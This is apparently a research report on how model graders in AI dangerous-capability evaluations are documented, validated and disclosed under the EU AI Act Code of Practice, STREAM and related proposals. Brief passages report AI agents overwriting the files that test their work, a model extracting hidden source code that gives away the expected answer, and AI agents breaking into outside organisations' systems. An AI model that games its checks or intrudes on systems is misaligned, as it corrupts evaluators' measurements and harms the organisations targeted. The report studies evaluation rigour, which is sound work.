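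Even perfect agreement between a model grader and experts would not establish external validity. In AISI's petunia test, the experts followed the rubric closely, so a model grader that matched all their grades would not have shown whether someone following the instructions would get a modified plant. For a harmless task, a developer could have laboratory staff carry out a sample of the protocols that the grader passed. For a dangerous one, it could at least ask experts whether each protocol would work, independently of the rubric. The glossary suggests the easier step of documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. To do this, a developer might write that its grader compares text with a reference protocol and cannot detect an error that the reference shares.

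The glossary's entry on reproducibility comes closest to describing the release of grader details. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of evaluation data and code, along with documentation of its methods and computing environment. Code that calls a model grader normally contains the grader's name, prompt and settings, and the rule for handling unreadable verdicts. The AI Office would then know more about the grader than someone reading a published report with full STREAM credit, except for how well the grader compared with experts. But the developer can use other evidence instead, such as a successful peer review or the use of publicly available interfaces and tools.

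A grader may also become unavailable. Developers must keep their documentation for at least ten years, but the chapter does not require them to keep the grader working. Years after a release, the AI Office could have the complete prompt but be unable to run it on the same model.

Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams need enough staff and engineering support to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is. This covers some grading errors, such as a program marking correct answers as wrong because it cannot read their format. The appendix does not mention errors that make the score too high, which is understandable in a document about systemic risk, since a score that is too low can lead a company to release a dangerous model. A company could reasonably work harder on its grader's sensitivity than on its specificity.

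Under Measure 1.2, the standards in Appendix 3 do not apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that companies run during development. A developer can therefore use an unvalidated grader to decide whether a partly trained model needs closer study. If the grader is too strict, that study may come late, though the full assessment before release should still happen.

### Where grader errors could change a decision

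Measure 4.1 requires developers that follow the Code to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the risk assessment. The Code's examples are a failure to bring out the model's full abilities and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Grader error is another such uncertainty, although the Code does not name it.

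The strict grader described earlier reported 22.4 percent for a model whose true score was 30 percent. If the threshold is 25 percent, this model would pass with a safety margin of two points but not with a margin of five. A developer cannot choose a sensible margin without estimating the grader's errors. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to give details of the margin, so an official could ask how the developer had allowed for those errors, even if the description of the scoring was vague.

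Grader errors can also affect which rules apply. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one for a given risk if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report if the model qualifies for every risk. Suppose the older model has a true score of 20 percent and the new one 24 percent. The strict grader would give them 15.6 and 18.3 percent, which shrinks the gap from four points to less than three. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors in this comparison, and a developer would also need its grader's error rates to set that margin.

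If a developer discovers that its grader was badly wrong, Measure 7.6 probably obliges it to update the Model Report. The measure applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, and one of its examples is evidence that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A small grading error would not require an update if the test result was far from any threshold.

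### What the public gets to see

The Code requires developers to publish much less than they report to the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, they publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and developers can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A sentence such as "The model stayed below our threshold on all biology tests" could be enough to describe the results. The Transparency chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented. The AI Office has to treat what it receives as confidential, so readers can't expect it to release the grader's details.

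The frontier AI laws of California and New York focus more on publication, but they don't specifically require information about graders either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can do all this without mentioning how it scored a test. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have made developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests, and in practice those records would have had to cover the grader. The state then amended the law to follow California's closely, and the amended version does not appear to include that requirement.

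### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them during the first year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine developers of general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026.

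Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Those experts could rerun a developer's test with a different grader.

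Under Article 91, the AI Office can also request any information it needs to check compliance, and it must warn the company of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. This makes the gap in the Code less serious than it looks. An official could ask a developer which model graded the answers and how often it agreed with experts, and a vague reply could lead to a fine. Whether officials ask will depend partly on staffing. Shortly before the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

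The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the rules on copyright and on summaries of training data. Separate requests covered security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring of models after release.

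The Commission has not published a list of recipients for the second set. In October, however, Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same three subjects. The requests came after the companies' AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations and the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. This account is second-hand, from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays it from the news outlet Euronews. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

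These accounts give no indication that the questions about external evaluations covered how the outside testers graded answers, though they could have. The incidents that prompted the questions had little to do with scoring.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what "how the model evaluations were scored" requires. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have published any guidance or decision on how developers should document a model grader.

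## Research checklists and proposed standards for model graders

The EU Code requires developers to describe how they scored an evaluation but does not specify the details. Researchers have proposed more specific checklists. Most cover evaluation in general and include only an item or two on graders, but two preprints from October 2026 focus on model graders and recommend reporting figures that STREAM and the government guidance leave out.

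### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for tests in which an agent uses tools to carry out a task, such as fixing a bug or changing a flight. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. A benchmark gets one point for each item it meets.

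Two items on the checklist concern model graders. The first requires the benchmark's developers to have evidence of the grader's accuracy, its consistency between runs and its agreement with humans. The second requires them to design the grader to withstand answers written to trick it. The first item is stricter than STREAM in one respect, because developers who never checked their grader fail it however well they explain the omission. But the checklist sets no minimum accuracy, so developers with evidence that their grader is mediocre would presumably pass.

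Most of the other scoring items concern rule-based graders, which STREAM hardly covers. For example, a program that searches a response for the right answer should account for the word "not", and should give no credit to an agent that lists every possible answer. If the score depends on unit tests, someone should have checked the tests.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in the scoring of seven and in the tasks of seven. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Some of the faults had large effects:

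| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the files that tested their work | 100% possible without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that returned empty responses |
| KernelBench | Random tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
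| OSWorld, browser tasks | The grader looked for page elements that websites had since changed | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena | Text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and a model grader accepted empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high |

Only one of the ten, WebArena, uses a model grader, so the table provides little evidence about model graders. WebArena's developers had not validated the grader, which accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks labelled "N/A". The paper attributes the inflated scores partly to text matching and does not report how much the model grader contributed. The largest errors in the table came from fixed rules and badly designed tasks, so replacing a model grader with a program does not by itself make a score reliable.

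One of the reporting items is that developers should publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This takes little work and would suit model graders well. For the invented biology test, a developer could give its grader 100 blank or off-topic answers and report how many passed. Every pass would be an error, and identifying it would not require a microbiologist. The check only finds crude mistakes, because a grader that rejects all 100 might still accept a plausible protocol with one wrong step.

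The checklist also distinguishes mentioning a weakness from measuring it. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI has used in its model releases, met 7 of the 13 reporting items. Its paper discusses the possibility of agents tricking the grader but does not estimate the effect on scores.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. Its grading program had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even when the database had never run it. Fixing this removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points. The review covers only benchmarks in use between January 2024 and March 2025, so the others may also have improved since then.

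### General reporting formats

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is partly for developers of models with systemic risk under the AI Act. It collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three standards in Appendix 3 of the EU Code. The suggestions cover benchmarks and uplift studies, from design to documentation. A developer unsure how to meet Appendix 3 could start there, but RAND calls the suggestions preliminary, and following them is voluntary.

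*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation. It recommends that reports cover who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. None of these six features is specifically about graders. The "how" feature covers the evaluators' procedure and what the scores mean, and the paper refers evaluators to other literature for details that depend on the type of test.

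Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0, 1 or 2 points. On procedure, three reports received 2 points and the other 17 received 1, for an average of 1.15. The average was only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Developers and testers evidently describe their methods more readily than the evaluators' access, selection and pay. But a report could earn one point on procedure with just a general overview, so the scores don't show how many reports described a grader.

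More recent projects try to put evaluation results into a standard format. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes disclosure cards in response to problems with reproducibility, accessibility and governance. EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, presents its own format in *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. EvalEval gathers results from many organisations and displays unreported information as a gap.

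Such a database could close a gap in STREAM if it included a field for ungraded answers. Developers with no failed gradings could enter zero, and readers could see when a developer had left the field blank.

### Checking the level of the scores

Lyu and Thompson end their study of workplace answers with a six-item reporting standard for model graders. Much of the standard concerns how high the scores are, because their graders' acceptance rates varied widely.

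Under the standard, evaluators name the quantity they want to estimate, such as a pass rate, before they choose a grader. In the paper, Lyu and Thompson show why the order matters by randomly splitting the tasks in half 1,000 times, choosing the best grader on one half by a given measure, and checking it on the other half.

| Measure used to choose the grader | Average error in the share of answers accepted |
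|---|---|
| Agreement with workers on which of two answers is better | 10.5 points |
| Average score closest to the workers' average | 17.3 points |
| Share of answers accepted closest to the workers' share | 5.8 points |

Choosing a grader by the share accepted rather than by ranking nearly halved the error and made the ranking only 1.8 points less accurate. The exact errors may not carry over to a new test, because the researchers had already seen how each grader performed on these tasks. Developers often choose by ranking instead. *PLawBench*, for instance, picked its grader by its correlation with legal experts.

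The standard also calls for the grader's average error and its direction, the spread of its scores relative to human scores, the full distribution, and the share of answers above several possible pass marks. On a pass-or-fail test, most of this can be calculated from how many answers the experts and the grader each passed, but STREAM doesn't require either count.

When the grader gives points, using several pass marks is more informative. For AISI's petunia test, for example, the shares of answers with at least 6 and at least 7 points would show how many had only just reached the pass mark of 5. The choice of pass mark made a large difference in Lyu and Thompson's workplace study. Claude Opus 4.7 and the workers disagreed on whether most answers were acceptable for 88 percent of occupations at a pass mark of 6 and for 48 percent at 8.

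Rankings can also mislead if evaluators leave out ties. Llama-3.3-70B gave almost every answer an 8 out of 9. It scored one answer higher than the other in only 5 percent of pairs, and in those pairs its ranking matched the workers' 63 percent of the time. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy across all pairs was 51 percent, about the same as guessing.

Perhaps the most original item is the comparison with a simple predictor. Lyu and Thompson trained a regression on the words in each answer, without information about the task or the occupation. It picked the answer that workers preferred in 64.3 percent of pairs, compared with 65.8 percent for the best model grader. Even a regression on an answer's length and position reached 59.2 percent. The word-based predictor had an advantage because it was trained on 36,649 worker ratings, and its predictions may partly reflect which model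 wrote an answer. Still, a developer that reports 65 percent agreement as evidence of expert judgment should first show that a word-based predictor does much worse.

A simple control is also useful for pass rates. After the researchers adjusted the graders to match the workers' acceptance rate, the remaining error was at most 0.1 points, but a constant that ignored the answers did about as well. A grader can therefore match the overall pass rate without being able to tell good answers from bad ones, so readers need evidence of both.

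The last two items concern the data behind the comparison. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin of error should account for this. Evaluators should also report how reliable the human scores are. The study itself is weak here because it has only one rating per answer. Its estimated reliability for average scores by occupation was 0.09, where 1 is perfect, so its results about occupations are uncertain.

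Evaluators who try many versions of a grader should confirm the chosen one on fresh data. Lyu and Thompson did this for a surprising result. When they showed a fine-tuned grader several answers together with worked examples, instead of one answer at a time, its correlation with workers' ratings of individual answers rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with the average score for each task fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Before repeating the test on 4,646 other ratings, they wrote down how large each change had to be to count, and both were large enough. The result held clearly only for closely related versions of one fine-tuned model, but the procedure would suit any developer that has refined a grader prompt many times.

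### Repeating and replacing the grader

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) takes ideas from wargaming, where referees have long had to decide without an answer key whether a move succeeds. Epstein argues that a reader needs to know how much freedom the grader had as well as which model it was.

The experiment uses 378 scripted moves from nine games of an exercise about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. For each move, the player gives arguments and claims a chance of success. The referee sets a difficulty and a bonus or penalty, and the roll of a 20-sided die then determines whether the move succeeds. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the referee. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty was 9 and the bonus was 2, so the move succeeded with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowed to set its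 own difficulty, chose 12 with no bonus, and the same move failed.

Some of the model referees started from the rulebook's difficulty and adjusted the result. Others judged freely. Epstein compares these with a rubric that the grader may adjust and with grading by overall impression, and measured how many outcomes changed when the same model ruled again or another model took over:

| Outcomes that changed | Adjusting the rulebook's result | Judging freely |
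|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 ran again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro ran again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change expected from run-to-run variation alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

Starting from a rule made both models much more consistent. Replacing one model with the other added only about 3 points to the variation each already showed, and that difference is uncertain because there were only nine games. This is a good reason to ask for a repeat run alongside a replacement, since a developer that reported only the 17.5 percent would make the two models seem to disagree far more than they do.

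Such variation matters more on smaller tests. Suppose a second run changes 6 percent of verdicts, with changes in either direction equally likely. On the 1,920 biology answers, about 115 verdicts would change, but most would cancel out, and the pass rate would typically move by about half a percentage point. On a test with 40 tasks, the pass rate would typically move by about 4 percentage points.

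A pass rate can also stay steady when changes in grading affect other conclusions. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and four of six alternative referees changed how often it appeared. Another depended on 190 rulings and held under all six, though a repeat run later changed it in one game. A model report might similarly rely on a handful of graded answers to claim that a model can complete the hardest step of a protocol.

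Epstein therefore proposes a paragraph for the methods section, called an adjudication statement. It would include:

- how far the grader may depart from the rubric, and whether it may abstain
- the grader's dated version, provider, settings and harness (the software around it), including how that software handles refusals and unreadable output
- the text of the rubric and the order in which the grader saw the items
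- for a single grader, the share of verdicts that change when another developer's model grades the same items
- the grader's share of the final score, or of the variation in scores
- the size of any human audit, who did it, and how often they disagreed with the grader
- the number of graded items behind each main conclusion
- the share of verdicts that change in a repeat run

The grader's share of the score is useful when a program checks part of the work. If a model grader controls 15 points out of 100, replacing it can change the total by at most 15 points. On the biology test the grader controls the whole score, so reporting its share adds no information. A developer could truthfully report the grader's share of variation instead and leave the impression that the grader hardly mattered. In the experiment, the choice of model accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in estimated chances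 of success, although replacing the model changed up to 17.5 percent of outcomes.

The panel experiment also casts doubt on using a grader's own confidence to find verdicts that humans should check. In 1,511 rulings, no panel member reported confidence low enough to count as "not sure". Disagreement within the panel also did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's.

No human experts judged the moves, so the experiment measures consistency but not accuracy. A grader could make the same mistake every time and still be perfectly consistent. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, and the providers may have updated the models in between. Epstein acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the results apply to ordinary rubric grading. The paper is not peer reviewed, and its author founded a wargaming consultancy that could profit from wider use of these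 methods.

### What the proposals add to STREAM

| Detail | STREAM | Zhu and colleagues | Lyu and Thompson | Epstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the grader | Base model and modifications | No specific item | No specific item | Dated version, provider, settings and harness |
| Instructions | Description and example prompt | Only through published code | No specific item | Full rubric |
| Comparison with humans | Report it or explain why there was none | Required | Required | Sample size, reviewers and disagreement rate |
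| Direction of the grader's errors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Variation between runs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers written to trick the grader | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unreadable grader output | No | No | No | How the software handled it |

The October proposals complement each other. Under Epstein's, a developer could report that its experts disagreed with the grader on 19 of 192 biology answers without revealing that 15 of the 19 were false passes. Under Lyu and Thompson's, it would report that the experts passed 38 answers and the grader passed 49, but not how often they agreed. With all three numbers, a reader can calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The two pass counts add up to 87, and subtracting the 19 disagreements and halving the result gives the 34 answers that both passed.

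No developer or government appears to have adopted either proposal, but both were published recently. Both are more demanding than STREAM, though much of the extra information takes little effort to report. A developer that has compared its grader with experts already has the pass counts and the direction of the errors. Reporting the version, settings and harness takes no extra work if the developer logged them during the test. Otherwise, these details are easily lost. Epstein, for example, acknowledges in the paper's own adjudication statement that the graders' exact versions and temperature settings were not recorded.

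A repeat run takes computing time but no experts, and it doesn't have to cover the whole test. If a developer regraded 300 of the biology answers, chosen at random, and 6 percent of the verdicts changed, the margin of error on that figure would be about 3 percentage points. Regrading with another company's model takes about as much computing time, but a developer may not want to send dangerous biology answers to a competitor, and the competitor's model may refuse to grade them. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers would avoid sharing the answers and might also avoid refusals.

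Fresh confirmation data is the expensive item because experts have to grade more answers. A developer could instead use half of its 192 expert-graded answers to refine the grader and the other half to validate it, but the sensitivity estimate would then depend on about 19 correct answers instead of 38. A developer with a limited budget would do better to start by publishing the pass counts and repeating the grading on a sample.

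## Grader details withheld for security or commercial reasons

Publishing some grader details raises reasonable concerns. The reference answer to a biology question may explain how to do something dangerous, a published rubric can enter the training data of later models, and a company may regard its grading method as a trade secret. These concerns hardly apply to other details, such as the grader's name.

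### Reasons for withholding

An information hazard is a danger that arises when true information spreads. The examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)* include detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about specific pathogens. In a test that asks for a laboratory protocol, the reference answer could be more dangerous than anything the tested model wrote, because experts have checked that it is correct. A rubric can also be hazardous, since its required steps show which parts of a protocol matter and its disqualifying errors show which mistakes are likely.

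*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, also discusses attention hazards, the risk that even a report without dangerous instructions could give someone the idea of misusing AI.

Contamination is also a problem for harmless tests. If questions and rubrics are online, a later model may learn them in training and score well from memory. According to UK AISI's summary, ISED argues for "selective disclosure" on the grounds that withholding sensitive datasets prevents both misuse and contamination. Scoring material can also leak during a test. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. A model with web access could look up a published rubric much more easily.

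Evaluators and developers may also have commercial reasons to withhold grader details. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several frontier developers, which would be harder if anyone could download the questions and rubrics. A developer that has paid experts to produce training data for its grader may not want to give that data to competitors.

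### Which details are sensitive

Applied to a typical biology test, the three reasons give roughly this result:

| Grader detail | Hazardous content? | Contamination risk? | Commercially sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | No | No | Rarely |
| Whether it was fine-tuned or had tools | No | No | Sometimes |
| Fine-tuning data | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| General instructions | Rarely | Slight | Sometimes |
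| Rubric for each question | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Reference answers | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Gradings per answer and how they were combined | No | No | Rarely |
| Number of answers without a valid grade | No | No | No |
| Number and qualifications of validating experts | No | No | No |
| Agreement statistic and validation counts | No | No | No |

A low agreement figure might embarrass a company, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon or copy the grader.

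Testers already publish some of these details for public benchmarks. UK AISI's *LABBench2*, a page about a biology research benchmark, names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader for several groups of questions. It also explains that answers the grader refused to grade count as unscored, which left 159 of 168 answers scored in one group. A developer could publish the same facts about a secret test without revealing any of its questions.

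One objection to disclosure is that a developer who knows the grader can train a model to write answers that the grader scores highly. This objection is weak for a developer's own tests, because the developer chose the grader. It is more serious for outside evaluators who reuse a test on later models. They could still publish the agreement figures and the number of ungraded answers, neither of which would help a developer much in gaming the grader.

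### Redacting the prompt

STREAM's sample text shows how a developer can publish a dangerous question and answer with parts blacked out. It hides the pathogen, the gene and the protocol steps, but gives the number of hidden steps, their approximate length and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile. Readers can see what kind of task the model was given without learning how to do it.

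Grader prompts are often easier to redact. The prompt in STREAM's sample text has general instructions followed by slots for the question, the response and the reference answer. All the hazardous content is in the slots, so a developer could publish the instructions in full.

Redaction doesn't work as well if the grader prompt contains a rubric written for one question. In AISI's petunia test, the grader was too lenient about whether an answer named a specific vector. If a similar rubric for a dangerous task read "must name [redacted]", readers could not tell how specific the answer had to be. A developer could add a complete rubric for a harmless question of the same type, written only for the report. This would show the style of grading without revealing the test's contents.

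STREAM requires redacted example questions to still convey how complex the task is, but says only that the grader prompt "can be redacted". A developer could therefore black out nearly all of the prompt and argue that it had printed one.

### Where grading falls in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Forum sorts information from biology tests by who should see it. Under its precautionary approach, information goes to a wider group only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. The brief doesn't mention graders, so the last column of this table is inference.

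| Tier | Recipients | What the Forum places there | Grader details that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | High-level methods, an example question, the method of calculating results, limitations | Name, general instructions, number of gradings, agreement with experts |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | In-depth methods, full threat models, details of model enhancements | Full rubric |
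| 3 | Those who need the information to manage the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Private datasets, specifics of training data, specific vulnerabilities | Reference answers, fine-tuning data |

The entry on analysis methodology is the best argument for putting most grader details in the public tier. Under it, developers should explain how they calculated quantitative results in enough detail for readers to assess them critically. Readers can't do that for a score of 26 percent without knowing how often the grader was wrong. For public benchmarks, the Forum wants the methods reported in full, which should include the grader's prompt.

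Tier 2 covers in-depth methods, including proprietary benchmarks. A developer with a private test could decide that everything about its grader belongs there and publish only that it had used an automated benchmark. The tiers are even less clear about fine-tuned graders. The Forum places details of fine-tuning in Tier 2, though many of the experts it consulted wanted them public. However, it was discussing changes to the tested model, and disclosing that the grader was fine-tuned would not make that model any more dangerous.

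The right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. If a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, some experts want more openness. More openness about graders makes sense in this case because a strict grader can make a dangerous model look safe. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold should therefore publish more about its grader than one that has declared its model dangerous.

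### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

Outside evaluators face the same choices when they publish their own reports. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard at its launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*. This was presumably AEF-1, which SecureBio helped develop and has adopted. SecureBio's published account of its practices lists how it meets the standard.

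Much of the account concerns independence. SecureBio discloses conflicts of interest, including whether it received funding for an assessment, and refuses money that depends on the results. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. These disclosures are useful because SecureBio also does business with the companies it assesses. Besides the licences, Mueller and Donoughe mention grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum.

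SecureBio commits to describing its methods in enough detail for readers to interpret the results appropriately. It discloses which evaluations it ran, the frameworks, tools and other settings it used, and which model versions it had access to and for how long. The list has no separate entry for the grader. A careful evaluator would count the grader as a setting, but another could omit it and still claim to have covered every item.

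Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. STREAM could use a similar rule for grader prompts, so that readers would know whether the missing text matters.

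SecureBio also protects its tests against contamination. It keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. It adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make it possible to detect leaked questions. When it runs private tests for developers, it gives them only summary statistics, not the solutions or other scoring information. A developer that wanted full STREAM credit for such a test would therefore have to ask SecureBio to write the grader description.

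### How SecureBio described grading for GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and published its own report. One of its tests, World Class Bio, has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. A rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain. The newer version scored 53.2 percent, plus or minus 0.6 points, and refused 4.9 percent of the time. The margin probably reflects variation between repeated runs of the tested model, and it is too narrow to include much grader error.

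The report is more specific about ABLE, a set of nine protein design tasks, and describes how each is scored. For instance, a structure file has to match one that a person prepared, and a recommended tool has to be on a list. Planning the whole workflow is scored with a "model-graded rubric" that covers necessary steps and useful technical details. SecureBio described the scoring without publishing a hazardous answer.

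The main text does not name the model that graded the plans, give its prompt or report how well it agreed with experts. It also does not state whether a person or a model applied the World Class Bio rubric. These details would have been especially helpful for the planning task, where GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run but often went on to suggest an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original criteria. The score depended on how the grader treated these responses, and two graders could easily disagree about them.

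The missing details also make it harder to compare reports. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the newer model 68 percent on World Class Bio and GPT-5.5 about 59 percent, roughly six points above GPT-5.5's April score of 53.2 percent. If refusals had counted as zero in April, leaving them out would raise that score only to about 56 percent. The rest of the difference could come from a different version of GPT-5.5, the software around it or a change in grading. SecureBio's summary doesn't explain the difference, though it refers readers to a full technical report for the methods.

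### What an attester would have to check

STREAM allows a developer to omit sensitive details without losing points if an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, has seen them. The developer must confirm in its model report that it shared the specific information, and the third party must provide a statement called an attestation. Developers may use this exception whenever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also accepts that third parties can confirm a developer's evaluations in appropriate contexts.

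STREAM asks for an attestation "relevant to this information", which leaves open how much the attester has to check. The possibilities differ greatly in what they tell a reader:

| What the attester did | What a reader learns about the grader's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Received the prompt and rubric | Nothing |
| Had biologists read them | Whether the rubric is sensible, but not whether the grader follows it |
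| Recalculated agreement from the developer's expert grades | The error rates, provided the developer's experts and sample were sound |
| Had its own experts regrade a random sample | The error rates, without relying on the developer's experts |

The grader in the petunia test did not follow the rubric, so reading the rubric would not have exposed the problem. An attester therefore has to see graded answers.

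An attester wouldn't need to have many answers regraded. In the invented biology test, the grader passes 26 percent of answers and the true score is 20 percent. About 31 percent of the passes are wrong, so experts who regraded ten random passes would have a more than 97 percent chance of finding a mistake. The strict grader makes most of its mistakes among the answers it fails, about 12 percent of which are correct. Experts would have to regrade 30 random failed answers to have the same chance of finding a mistake. An attester should therefore check both passed and failed answers.

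For the first grader, the attester might then write: "Our microbiologists regraded 30 random passes and 30 random fails. They overturned nine passes and one fail." A reader could calculate that about 70 percent of the passes and 3 percent of the fails were correct answers, which gives a corrected score of about 21 percent, plus or minus roughly 6 points. The statement contains nothing hazardous and reveals no trade secret, so neither security nor commercial reasons justify replacing it with a confirmation only that the attester saw the rubric.

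The attester also needs time and the freedom to publish what it finds. Reed and colleagues note that developers already share many details with AI safety institutes, but that testing before release is sometimes done under severe time pressure. SecureBio had its GPT-5.5 versions for eight days. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, and disputes have already arisen over publishing the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. If a developer vetoed the sentence about the nine overturned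 passes, readers would learn little from the attestation.

When an outside evaluator such as SecureBio both holds the rubric and does the grading, it can't independently attest to its own accuracy, so a second body would have to regrade the sample. Each new model also needs its own check. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar point about verification in general and would limit any finding to the version the evaluators examined.

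## How three model reports from spring 2025 compared with STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM retrospectively to three model reports: OpenAI's on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). STREAM came out in August, so the scores show what developers chose to disclose before the standard existed. They are a baseline for later reports and do not measure compliance.

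### How the reports were chosen and scored

Reed and colleagues looked for public reports on leading models that described chemical and biological tests in enough detail to score. For practical reasons, they stopped at three reports, one per company. Each company had also voluntarily committed to testing for these risks. The selection leaves out the companies that published least, some of which had released no report on their main model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares models from seven developers, lists "None" for DeepSeek R1's chemical and biological tests.

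Two of the three authors usually scored each test independently and wrote down a reason for every score. Only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then met to discuss the scores, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent the scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

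The procedure is careful, but the paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed before they met, so readers can't tell how much the totals depend on who did the scoring. All three analysts had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to cover. An outsider working only from the text might have scored some criteria differently.

### What the totals count

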